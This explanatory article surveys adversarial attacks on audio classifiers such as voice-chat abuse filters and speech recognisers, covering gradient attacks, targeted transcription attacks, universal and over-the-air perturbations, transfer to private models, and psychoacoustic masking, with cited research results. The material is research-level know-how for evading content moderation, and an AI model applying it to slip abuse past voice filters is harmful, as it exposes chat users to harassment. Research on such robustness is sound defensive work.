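# Adversarial robustness of audio classifiers when the altered sound stays intelligible to people

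## What does an audio classifier do, and what does it mean to fool one?

An audio classifier is a model that assigns a recording to a category. Some classifiers separate abusive from acceptable speech in voice chat. Others tell a real voice from a synthetic one, match an upload against a catalogue of copyrighted songs, or label a noise as a dog or a siren. All of them make mistakes. Sometimes a person alters a recording and the classifier changes its answer, even though a listener still hears the same words. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving the right answer when people change its input to make it fail.

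Such a failure matters little unless people can still understand the words. An insult that nobody can make out does little harm, so someone trying to get abuse past a filter needs a sound that the model misclassifies but the target understands.

### One second of speech

A microphone measures air pressure many times a second, and each measurement becomes a number called a sample. Speech models commonly work at 16,000 samples a second, so one second of speech reaches the classifier as a row of 16,000 numbers. Roblox, an online game platform with a large voice chat, publishes sample code for version 2 of its open voice safety classifier. The code loads a recording at 16,000 samples a second and cuts anything longer than 15 seconds into 15-second windows. The windows do not overlap, so a phrase that crosses a cut is split between two windows.

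The program often normalises the audio next, by subtracting the average from every sample and dividing by the standard deviation, so that loud and quiet recordings of the same sentence come out alike. Roblox's code includes this step but leaves it off by default. With it off, halving the volume halves every number the network receives.

Many classifiers then turn the samples into a log-mel spectrogram. The program takes a short slice of sound, typically 25 milliseconds, measures the energy at each frequency, and moves on by 10 milliseconds to the next slice. It adds up the energies in bands that are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing resolves pitch (the "mel" scale), and takes the logarithm of each sum, because listeners judge loudness by ratios. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) describes a detector of malicious speech that uses 80 such bands. One second of speech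 becomes a grid of about 100 columns of 80 numbers, with time along one side and pitch along the other. Version 2 of the Roblox classifier instead uses the architecture of WavLM, a speech model that takes the samples directly and learns its own filters in its first layers. In both designs, everything the network processes is computed from the samples, so anyone who can change the samples can change all of it.

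The network is a long series of multiplications and additions whose weights come from training. It produces one number per category, and a final function (the sigmoid) converts each number into a score between 0 and 1. Version 2 has six scores: discrimination, harassment, sexual content, illegal and regulated goods, dating, and profanity. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn these scores into a decision. In Roblox's own evaluation, a clip counted as abusive if any of the six scores exceeded the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses an abusive clip whether its highest score is 0.49 or 0.02, although a far smaller change could have caused the first miss.

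### Judging the sound or judging a transcript

Many moderation systems use automatic speech recognition to convert speech to text, then run an ordinary text filter on the transcript instead of scoring the sound itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, concluded that most commercial products work this way. They inferred this from how the products respond to requests, since the vendors have not published their designs.

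The two-stage design can fail if the recogniser gets the one offensive word wrong, because the text filter then has nothing to find. Wang and colleagues mention speakers who say "beach" for the insult that sounds like it, and ordinary noise can cause similar errors. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compared the two designs on spoken commands under heavy noise. The recogniser, Whisper large-v3, garbled key words and the language model behind it made mistakes, while a model that took the speech directly could often still recover the command. However, the direct model identified one request correctly but put "rock" where the speaker had said "rap", a word that a correct transcript would have preserved. These are a few chosen examples, so they illustrate how each design fails but give little indication of how often.

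Accent matters too. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) tested intent and topic classification in German and found that text models did best on the standard language, while speech models tended to do better on dialect. A transcript also drops tone. *Seamless* (2023), a paper on speech translation, gives this as a reason to classify speech without text, because a threatening intonation can make harmless words abusive. *MuTox* (2024) supplied human-annotated toxicity data in 30 languages for classifiers of that kind.

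But classifiers that work on the sound still depend heavily on words. In *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024) tested a direct classifier on human-labelled English voice chat. They measured average precision, which summarises over all thresholds how many of the flagged clips are truly abusive (100 is perfect). The model scored 94 on profanity but only 37 on bullying and 35 on dating and sexting. Part of that gap arises because common categories score higher on this measure, and profanity was far more common in the test set. But racist speech was slightly rarer than bullying and still scored 66, which supports the researchers' view that the model does better where particular keywords reveal the abuse.

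The two designs also share some errors through the training data. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* explains that transcribing all the company's voice chat would be too slow and too costly, so Roblox built a compact model that scores the sound. To get training labels, it split recordings at the silences, transcribed the pieces and ran its text filter over the transcripts. If the recogniser regularly mistranscribes a phrase as something innocent, that phrase therefore enters the training data labelled as innocent. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) says that labels from transcripts cannot fully capture the nuances of voice chat, and describes a later training stage on human-labelled clips to compensate.

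### One insult and three ways to miss it

Suppose a player says "Get lost, you worthless idiot" in voice chat, and the platform flags every clip that scores above 0.5. (The scores here are invented.)

On Monday the player uses a cheap microphone with a television on in the background. The clip scores 0.35 and goes through. Nobody altered the sound to mislead the model, so this is an ordinary error.

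On Tuesday the player turns on a voice changer that raises the pitch, because friends say it gets past the filter. The others notice the squeaky voice but understand every word, and the clip again scores 0.35. This is a user-made evasion, which is a deliberate change by an ordinary user who did not use the model to compute it.

On Wednesday the player plays an altered recording of the insult. A program made small adjustments to the samples, checked which ones lowered the score, and continued until the score fell to 0.35. The added sound is like a faint hiss, if a listener notices it at all. The recording is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered by searching for changes that shift the model's output.

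Listeners would write down the same sentence on all three days, and the platform's log would contain the same score. The failures differ in how the sound was made, which neither the score nor the transcript records, and they may also differ in how the clip sounds. All three clips are intelligible, meaning that listeners can recover the words. Only the hiss could meet the stricter standard of being imperceptible, meaning that listeners cannot tell the altered recording from the original. Some cases are mixed, as when someone tries hundreds of voice effects against the model and keeps whichever works, combining a user's tools with an attacker's method.

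The field uses "adversarial example" more loosely than this. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change, "often with only minimal perturbation". It then applies the term to images that got past a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers had found 100 of these images among 4,600 that the detector was unsure about, and the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred the pictures. If the term covers only inputs found by a search against the model, those images are closer to Tuesday's voice changer than to Wednesday's hiss.

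### The size of a change and the attacker's access

A perturbation is any change that someone makes to a recording before the model receives it, whether a hiss or a pitch shift. For added sound, the usual measure of size is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the original sound with the power of the addition, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (power of the original ÷ power of the change)

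A figure of x decibels (dB) means that the speech has 10^(x/10) times the power of the added sound, so higher figures mean quieter changes. Every 10 dB multiplies this ratio by ten, and every 3 dB roughly doubles it. At 27 dB, which is 30 less 3, the ratio is about half of 1,000, or 500. Power grows with the square of a wave's height, so the added wave is about 1/22 as tall as the speech wave. The noisy commands described above had an SNR of 5 dB, so the noise had almost a third of the power of the speech.

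SNR works well for added hiss but poorly for many everyday edits. If someone speeds up a recording by 5%, every word stays clear, yet nearly every sample differs from the original sample at the same position. Subtracting the original from the edited version leaves a difference about as powerful as the speech itself. A low SNR therefore does not show that the words are unintelligible, and SNR cannot be used to rank the effects of a voice changer and a hiss.

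Attackers also differ in what they know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including the model's internals. The attacker can use those internals to compute gradients, which show how the score changes with each sample in the recording. A black-box attacker can only submit recordings and see the resulting scores, or in some cases only the final decisions. One way around this limit is transfer, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on a model they can inspect and tries it on one they can't.

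The Roblox classifier shows why the distinction matters in practice. The safety nonprofit ROOST lists version 3 among its open models, under a licence that lets anyone download the weights, so anyone can mount a white-box attack on that copy. Roblox keeps developing the models it runs internally, so a perturbation computed on the public copy would have to transfer to whichever model the platform is running at the time.

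An adaptive attack is designed to get around a defence the attacker knows about. If a platform removes high frequencies before classification, for example, an adaptive attacker puts the perturbation into the low ones. NIST insists on testing defences against adaptive attacks because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

### How much a classifier misses when nobody attacks it

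At a given threshold, a classifier's recall is the share of abusive clips it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless clips it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the matching false-positive rate. Roblox reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. When it announced version 3, it mentioned peaks of 10,000 requests a second. If nearly all of those were harmless, even a 1% rate would produce almost 100 wrong flags every second.

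| Version | Released | Languages | Training audio | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | English | about 2,400 hours, machine-labelled | 30.9% (English) |
| 2 | April 2025 | 8 | over 100,000 hours, machine- and human-labelled | 59.1% (English) |
| 3 | June 2026 | 30 | 250,000 hours machine-labelled, 29,000 hours human-labelled | 61% (weighted across languages) |

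According to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), the 61% for version 3 is an average weighted by each language's share of Roblox voice chat. A plain average of the 29 rows in Roblox's model card is about 48%, so the weighting makes the model look better as a multilingual tool. The card lists recall of 67.9% for English and 75.2% for Polish, but 29.5% for Czech, and eleven rows are below 40%.

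Even in English the model misses almost a third of the abuse. The card also lists its precision for English, the share of flagged clips that were abusive, as 68.5%. Together the two figures imply that about 3% of the test clips contained abuse. Out of 1,000 such clips, about 31 are abusive. The classifier flags 21 of them and misses 10, and it also flags about 10 harmless clips.

Progress between versions is less clear than the table suggests. Roblox reports a 14% relative gain in weighted recall for the eight languages that both versions cover. But the two model cards show higher recall for version 3 only in English, and lower recall in the other seven languages (German falls from 74.1% to 67.4%). English may dominate the weighting, or the test sets may have changed along with the policy categories, which grew from six to eight.

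The mix of clips in a test affects the results as much as the model does. Roblox's card for version 1 reports an average precision of 94.48% for the same model that reached 30.9% recall in the table. More than half the clips in the card's test were violations, so a few false alarms among the harmless clips barely lowered precision. In live chat, where harmless clips vastly outnumber abusive ones, the same rate of false alarms would produce far more false flags than correct ones, so the threshold has to be higher.

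Roblox's test clips come from its own voice chat, so a few of the speakers may have been trying to get past the filter, and the published figures do not separate them out. In a cleaner test, Wang and colleagues turned abusive, pornographic and spam texts into synthetic speech and submitted 100 unaltered clips per category to each moderation system. On abuse and insults, the commercial products flagged between 79 and 96 of the 100. On spam, Baidu flagged 50 and Tencent 33, though some of those messages may not have broken the vendors' rules. The researchers report no false-positive rates, so their results cannot be compared directly with Roblox's, but they do show that clear, undisguised speech can get through. Wang and colleagues then edited only the clips that the systems had flagged, because there is no way to tell whether an edit fooled a system that had already missed the original.

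## How can a tiny change to the sound flip the output?

The program that altered Wednesday's recording had to raise or lower each of the 16,000 samples in a second of speech. There are 2^16,000 possible combinations, too many to try, but the calculation that developers use to train a classifier also gives the direction in which to change each sample.

### The gradient and the one-step attack

Training depends on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. For an abusive clip with a score of p, a common choice is −ln p, which equals 0.22 when p is 0.80 and 1.05 when p is 0.35. A training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker with white-box access runs the same calculation on the recording's samples and leaves the weights unchanged.

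The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the recording, written ∇ₓL(x, y), where x is the recording and y is the correct label. It contains one number per sample. If the number for sample 5,000 is 0.3, raising that sample by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.0003. One backward pass through the network produces all 16,000 numbers. This also works when the model first converts the recording to a spectrogram, because that conversion is differentiable too.

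Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack changes every sample by the same small amount ε, raising it where the gradient of the loss is positive and lowering it where the gradient is negative. If the loss were linear, no other change of at most ε per sample would increase it more. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t uses the loss L(x, t) and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

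In *Decoding Deception*, Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) tested the single-step attack on several speech recognisers. They measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Wav2Vec, a recogniser that takes the samples directly, had an error rate of 3.3% on unaltered recordings. The attack did serious damage only when the change was fairly strong. It raised the error rate to 3.9% at an SNR of about 42 dB, 15.4% at 32 dB and 45.4% at 22 dB.

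### Why thousands of small pushes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a model far simpler than a speech network. A linear classifier multiplies each sample by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The sigmoid then converts z into a score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a classifier gives the insult a score of 0.80, which corresponds to z = 1.39. Samples lie between −1 and 1, and each weight is either 0.125 or −0.125. The attacker may change each sample by 0.001.

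If the attacker lowers the samples with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, every change reduces z. The total reduction is 16,000 × 0.001 × 0.125 = 2, which lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.35.

Now suppose a coin toss decides the direction of each push, so most of the pushes cancel. The typical size of a sum of 16,000 random +1s and −1s is the square root of 16,000, about 126, so z typically moves by 126 × 0.001 × 0.125, or 0.016, and the score changes by about 0.0025. The random and aligned changes have the same power and therefore the same SNR, but the aligned one moves z about 126 times as far. For random hiss to match it, every push would have to be about 126 times as large, an increase of 42 dB. If the aligned change were 40 dB below the speech, the matching hiss would be about 2 dB more powerful than the speech.

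The factor of 126 is the maximum for one second of sound. The ratio is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, and it reaches √n only when all n weights have the same absolute value. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 100, and if only 100 samples had any weight, it would be at most 10. The maximum is higher for longer clips. A 15-second window has 240,000 samples, so its maximum is about 490.

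The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change that exactly reverses a linear classifier's output, z. Each sample moves by 2|z| divided by the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 0.0014 in this example. The textbook also requires the right answer to stay the same, so the recording must lie further from the true boundary between the categories than from the classifier's boundary. If listeners weighed the samples exactly as the classifier does, any change that fooled the model would fool them too. The arithmetic therefore explains how small changes to many samples add up, but not why a model gives weight to patterns that people barely hear.

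### Many steps instead of one

A speech network is not linear, so the linear approximation holds only close to the original recording. Many networks consist of a vast number of linear pieces joined at their edges. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the pieces that a straight line crosses on its way from an input to its FGSM version. The two ends lay on different pieces, whereas the linear explanation, if complete, would put them on the same one. The line also crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The gradient at the original recording is still useful to an attacker, but it becomes less accurate as the attacker moves away from that recording.

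The remedy is to take a small step, recalculate the gradient and step again. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. If a sample moves more than ε from its original value, the clip operation returns it to that limit. The attack fixes the maximum change and searches for the greatest error within that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also used the attack for defence, by training networks on the inputs it produces.

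The budget ε, the most that any sample may change, can scale with the loudness of the clip. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) requires a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, which gives ε = √(P / 10^2.7), where P is the average power of the speech. If a typical sample has a size of 0.1, no sample may change by more than about 0.0045.

A minimum-distortion attack turns the problem round. The attacker fixes the output t and looks for the smallest change δ that produces it:

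minimise ‖δ‖² + c · L(x + δ, t)

The first term is the energy of the change, and the second measures how far the model is from the output the attacker wants. A small c keeps the change quiet, but the attack may fail. A larger c makes success more likely but the change louder. PGD is useful for measuring how much accuracy a model loses at a set level, such as 27 dB, while the minimum-distortion method is useful for finding how quiet an attack on a given clip can be.

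### Carlini and Wagner's chosen sentences

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered ordinary recordings so that a speech recogniser transcribed them as any sentence they chose. They used a minimum-distortion attack on Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, to which they had white-box access. Before 2018, researchers could only make a recogniser transcribe a recording as something that sounded similar, or build a strange noise that it recognised as a command.

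DeepSpeech divides each second of audio into 50 frames and gives a probability for every character in every frame. A phrase can be spread across the frames in many ways, so the loss function adds the probabilities of all these alignments and takes the negative logarithm. Carlini and Wagner altered the audio to lower this loss for the target sentence, while capping how large the change to any sample could be. Each time they found a change that produced the target sentence, they lowered the cap and searched again, until they could find no more.

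Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from the Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. An attempt counted as a success only if the recogniser's output matched the target letter for letter. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. The change averaged −31 dB, meaning that its peak was about 1/35 as high as the peak of the speech, and 95% of the changes fell between −15 and −45 dB. These figures compare peak levels, so they are not signal-to-noise ratios. Carlini and Wagner posted the clips for readers to judge and reported no listening test.

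Carlini and Wagner needed louder changes for some target transcripts than for others. Each extra character in the target sentence required a change about 0.1 dB louder. Making five-second clips of classical music transcribe as speech took a louder change, 20 dB below the recording, and making DeepSpeech output a character for every frame took one 18 dB below. Silence was the easiest target. A change more than 45 dB below the recording could make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing, which would leave a transcript-based filter with nothing to check.

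The researchers also tested the linear explanation on sound. A single FGSM step could cause some error in the transcript but could not produce a chosen sentence. At first the loss fell faster along the FGSM direction than along the direction of a known adversarial example, but it soon levelled off far short of the target. The researchers attributed this to the non-linear steps in the spectral processing and in the recurrent network that follows.

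Adding random noise too weak to disturb ordinary transcription destroyed the effect of these finely tuned changes. Carlini and Wagner could make the attack withstand such noise by allowing for it during the search, but this made the change about 10 dB louder. Making the attack withstand MP3 compression instead made the change about 15 dB louder.

### Accident or real pattern?

Researchers still disagree about why models have such weak directions. An early proposal held that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets scattered among the normal inputs. Like rational numbers among the real numbers, these pockets would be everywhere, but a random draw would almost never hit one. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) repeats the standard objection that this proposal doesn't explain why a classifier would have pockets. The linear explanation does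 give a reason for adversarial examples. It also accounts for transfer, since the same change will fool separately trained models if they converge on similar weights.

A rival view, also described there, is that the model has learned a real pattern in the data. Training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can hear it. Suppose abusive clips in the training data came disproportionately from cheap headsets that leave a faint high-frequency trace. A classifier that used the trace would score better on test clips from the same source, but an attacker could remove it without changing the words. In this account, the features the model relies on do predict the label, but listeners don't use them and a small change can reverse them.

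A more recent possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one partly activates others. An attacker could exploit this by making small changes to many overlapping features whose side effects add up. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that changing either superposition or robustness in toy models changed the other. In a full-size image classifier, they showed only that making the model more robust reduced superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is much weaker there.

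*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects two rival explanations, fragile features and overlap between stored features. Adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, so it has fewer to store and they overlap less. The dropped features were, on average, the ones that interfered most. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. The explanations are also more compatible than the debate suggests, because small changes must somehow add up to affect a fragile feature, and the network's linear arithmetic lets them do so.

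### One sound for every recording, and the trip through the air

All the attacks so far compute a new change for each recording. That suits someone who uploads a file, but a person talking live in voice chat has no finished recording to work on. A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker prepares once and adds to anything. To find it, the attacker maximises the average loss over many training clips:

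maximise (1/N) · [L(x₁ + δ, y₁) + … + L(x_N + δ, y_N)], with no sample of δ larger than ε

A universal perturbation, a single change added to many recordings, works to the extent that the gradients for those recordings point the same way. It is therefore usually less effective on any one recording than a change made for that recording alone. Carlini and Wagner left open whether universal perturbations exist for speech recognition.

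An attack known as Muting Whisper places the same prepared sound in front of every utterance. When Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it for comparison in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the recogniser Whisper-small had a word error rate of 99.5%. An empty transcript would score 100%, because every missing word counts as an error. The attack was much less effective on copies of the model with adversarial training, where the error rate was about 6%, close to the rate on clean speech. Filtering out the high frequencies also brought the error rate down, to 7.5%.

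Playing the altered sound through a loudspeaker also makes the attack harder. The speaker and the microphone each strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, the room adds noise, and the walls reflect delayed copies of the sound. An echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds late, or 160 samples at the usual sampling rate. Each recorded sample therefore mixes the change chosen for it with changes meant for other samples, and many of these cancel, much as the random changes did in the linear example. Carlini and Wagner's clips stopped working when played aloud.

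An attacker can prepare for this by simulating many rooms and devices and maximising the classifier's average loss across them. The change must then work under every echo pattern at once, so it can't depend on exact timing and generally has to be louder.

### Models the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker without access to the model's weights can estimate a gradient by slightly raising one audio sample, then lowering it, and comparing the two outputs. Doing this for every sample in one second of speech takes 32,000 queries. Aravindhan G and colleagues reduced the number of queries by picking samples at random, and used only the final transcripts. They reached a word error rate of 50% on Whisper, but at an SNR of 1.5 to 4 dB, which means the added sound had 40% to 70% of the speech's power. It is usually better to build the attack on another model and transfer it to the target, and three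 studies from 2026 examine how widely this works.

Nafez and colleagues studied organisations that download a public recogniser, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the fine-tuned model private. They fine-tuned four public models (two versions of Whisper, plus Wav2Vec2 and MMS) on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then altered recordings by running a 50-step version of PGD against the public originals at 27 dB, without querying the private versions, and tested the altered recordings on those private versions. The private models' average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

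Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered the error rate under attack by only four or five percentage points, leaving it near 82%.

The same experiments also test the square-root argument. On Polish, background babble at 15 dB raised the error rates of three fine-tuned models from 9–12% to 13–23%. The computed change at 27 dB, with about one-sixteenth of the babble's power, raised them to 84–87%. The ratio of 126 does not apply here because babble is not random hiss and the models are not linear, but aligned pushes clearly still have an advantage.

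The errors varied with the model's design. Wav2Vec2 and MMS broke words into misspelled fragments. Whisper often produced fluent text that had nothing to do with the recording. For example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. Someone who read that transcript without hearing the clip would have no reason to suspect an error.

Nafez and colleagues also proposed a defence that fine-tunes the private model on attacks computed against the public one, mixes in attacks that work on both, and penalises the model when an attack shifts its internal representation. This cut the average error rate under attack to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training. The error rate on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%, as one would expect if some fragile features had been helping the model recognise clean speech. An adaptive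 attacker who trained a substitute model with the same defence raised the error rate to 43.1% on Polish and Portuguese, and white-box attacks on the defended models produced error rates between 54% and 61%.

Nafez and colleagues tested only recognisers. A classifier with six or eight categories, such as Roblox's, may behave differently, but their result still makes it hard to rely on private fine-tuning for protection.

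Liao and colleagues changed the kind of perturbation. Their attack passes the recording through WavLM, which describes each short slice of speech by a list of features that reflect its sounds and phonetic content. The attack alters the features, and a vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound, produces a new recording:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), where ‖δ‖ is at most 10% of ‖E(x)‖

E is the WavLM encoder and V is the vocoder. The gradient runs from the recogniser's loss back through the vocoder to the features. Running 50 gradient steps takes about ten seconds per clip. Because the vocoder rebuilds the whole waveform, the 10% budget can't be converted to decibels of added noise.

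The researchers computed the attack on Whisper-small alone, which raised its word error rate on English audiobooks from 4.8% to 75.4%. Rebuilding the speech with the vocoder but without the attack gave only 6.6%, so the attack caused most of the increase. The attacked clips also produced error rates of 53.0% on Whisper-large, 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on Wav2Vec2, the last two of which have a different architecture from Whisper. When they computed the attack on a version of Whisper-small tuned to Mandarin, the character error rate in that language rose from 6.3% to 72.3%. Ten volunteers who transcribed the altered English clips made errors in 5.5% of the words.

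The attack also worked against defences that stop added noise. Four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small had error rates of 67% to 71% on English under this attack, compared with 30% to 39% under the best conventional attack. Those models were trained to withstand small changes to individual samples, but the vocoder alters the speech in a way that no such small changes could reproduce.

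For the over-the-air test, Liao and colleagues played 100 English utterances, spoken by three people, through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The error rate was 7.5% for the unaltered clips and 78.2% for the altered ones, which rules out playback as the cause of the higher rate. But the phones faced the loudspeaker indoors at a fixed volume, so the results may not hold on a noisy street or for a phone in a pocket.

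*Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026) studies attacks on everyday sounds instead of speech. The target systems depend on CLAP, a family of models that place sounds and text descriptions in a shared space, so that a recording of a siren lands near the words "a siren". A program can classify a sound by finding the nearest description, and many larger systems use a CLAP encoder as their first stage. The researchers worked only with four public CLAP models and never queried the target systems.

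One of the two attacks compared used 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter an existing recording by at most 0.0025 per sample, which gave an average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 28 to 32 dB. In the other, called a concept attack, a sound generator produced a new meow or gunshot while the gradient of the CLAP models steered it towards the wrong label. The result is an adversarial example in the broad sense, although there is no original recording to compare it with.

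The four public models gave the attacker's chosen label to 82–91% of the altered recordings from ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of everyday sound. The table shows the results on three systems that were not used to develop the attack. "Any error" is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, and "chosen label" is the share of all clips that received the attacker's chosen label.

| System | Audio encoder | Altered recording: any error / chosen label | Concept attack: any error / chosen label |
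|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 1 | A public CLAP model, unchanged | 71.2% / 26.5% | 88.0% / 45.4% |
| Pengi | Fine-tuned from a CLAP-trained encoder | 49.8% / 14.3% | 86.2% / 31.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | CLAP design, trained separately | 18.3% / 3.3% | 69.2% / 8.2% |

With 50 labels to choose from, a random guess would match the target label 2% of the time, so the altered recordings barely steered Audio Flamingo 2. In the dispute about causes, the steady decline down the table suggests that much of the effect of small perturbations depends on a model's particular weights. If they worked mainly by reversing regularities that any model would learn from similar data, they should transfer well to a separately trained encoder of the same design, and here they mostly did not. This is only a hint, because the training data also differed.

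Torp and colleagues also played their sounds through a small loudspeaker outdoors in Hollywood and recorded them with an iPhone. Concept attacks on Audio Flamingo 2 produced the chosen label in 18% to 19% of cases, compared with 1% to 12% for the altered recordings. On ESC-50, the concept attacks succeeded more than twice as often as they did without playback. This is odd because street noise should weaken an attack, so some of the successes may come from the noise or from the choice of clips.

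A larger doubt is whether the sounds produced by the concept attack still belonged to their original categories. A sound passed if at least one of two other audio models classified it there with confidence. No human listeners took part, so some of the "gunshots" that the classifiers labeled as hammering may sound like hammering to people as well.

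## How is it shown that people still understand the altered sound?

A claim that a classifier failed on intelligible sound needs evidence from listeners. Torp and colleagues did not collect any. Other researchers have, but their tests measure very different things.

### Four properties that papers often merge

Papers on altered audio often treat four properties as one: whether the change is inaudible, whether the sound quality is acceptable for ordinary use, whether listeners can recover the words, and whether the correct label stays the same, as when an insult remains insulting after the change.

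Suppose a player shouts "Get lost, you worthless idiot" through an effect that makes the voice crackle like a badly tuned radio. Everybody hears the crackle, and few people would accept such poor quality on a phone call, but they all write down the same five words and agree that it is an insult. A voice filter that lets the clip through has failed, because the effect changed neither the words people hear nor the label they give them.

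If a change really is inaudible, the other three properties follow, but acceptable quality and recoverable words don't always occur together. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, asked 20 volunteers to rate speech from several attacks on a scale from 0 to 5. Two older tools, E2E-VGuard and AudioShield, alter speech to protect it from voice cloning or automatic transcription. Their altered speech scored almost the same for sound quality (2.67 and 2.63), but E2E-VGuard scored 4.29 for keeping the content and AudioShield only 3.32.

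The correct label for a clip can also change when its words don't. A voice effect that turns a menacing "I know where you live" into a squeaky cartoon voice preserves every word, but people may disagree about whether it is still a threat. A cloned voice is synthetic whatever it says and whatever listeners think of it, so the label for a deepfake detector has to come from a record of how someone made the clip.

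### How speech can hide noise

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby pitches inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect, called auditory masking, to discard detail that people would not hear. An attacker can use it to add noise that the speech will mask. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculated how much noise each part of a recording can mask.

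The program cuts the recording into overlapping slices of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) and measures the level at each frequency, treating the loudest as 96 dB. It then finds maskers, which are frequencies louder than their neighbours. A masker must also be loud enough for people to hear in silence and be the strongest component within half a Bark, a unit of pitch that divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands.

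Each masker hides noise up to a threshold T:

T = P − 6.025 − 0.275 · b + S

A masker's effect weakens with distance in pitch, measured in Bark. Towards lower pitches, it falls by 27 dB per Bark. Towards higher pitches, it falls more slowly when the masker's level, P, is above 40 dB, at a rate of 27 − 0.37 · (P − 40) dB per Bark.

A vowel component at 1,000 Hz and 80 dB lies at about 8.5 Bark, so it hides noise at its own frequency up to about 72 dB. The limit is 59 dB one Bark higher, near 1,170 Hz, and 45 dB one Bark lower, near 850 Hz. The program adds the power of all these thresholds and the threshold of hearing in silence to get one limit for each frequency in each slice. In a pause between words, with few maskers, the limit at 1,000 Hz can drop to about 3 dB.

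The attack adds a penalty to the usual loss:

minimise L(x + δ, t) + α · (average excess of the noise over the threshold)

Noise below the threshold adds nothing to the penalty, however much energy it has. Qin and colleagues found the penalty hard to minimise from scratch, so they worked in two stages. In the first 1,000 steps, they used Carlini and Wagner's method to look for any small change that produced the target sentence. In the next 4,000 steps, they removed the cap on changes to individual samples and pushed the noise below the threshold. The program regularly checked whether the attack still worked, and raised α, the weight on the penalty, by 20% if it did or lowered it by 20% if it didn't. All 1,000 altered recordings made the recogniser, Google's Lingvo, output the chosen sentence.

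A masking model depends on an assumed playback volume, so a listener who turns the sound up may hear noise that the model classifies as inaudible. Passing the model is also not independent evidence that people can't hear the noise if the attack optimised the noise to pass that model.

### Listening tests from 2018 and 2019

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used the masking model from MP3 compression to hide commands from listeners. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser, and let the noise exceed the hearing threshold by 0, 20 or 40 dB.

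In one listening test, 22 people wearing headphones in a soundproofed room each typed out what they heard in 21 clips, which they could replay as often as they liked. Nine clips were originals, nine were altered, and three contained only the added noise. The listeners' word error rate was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the altered clips. The rate was high even for unaltered speech because the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* and none of the listeners was a native speaker of English. No listener recognised any speech in the isolated noise or transcribed a hidden command.

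The alterations audibly reduced the sound quality, though people could still understand the words. Schönherr and colleagues asked 30 people to rate versions of nine recordings from 0 to 100, with the original hidden among them, and excluded three who could not reliably identify the best or the worst version. Listeners usually rated the original above the altered versions. The altered versions often scored above 80 and close to the original for only one of the nine, a recording of birdsong.

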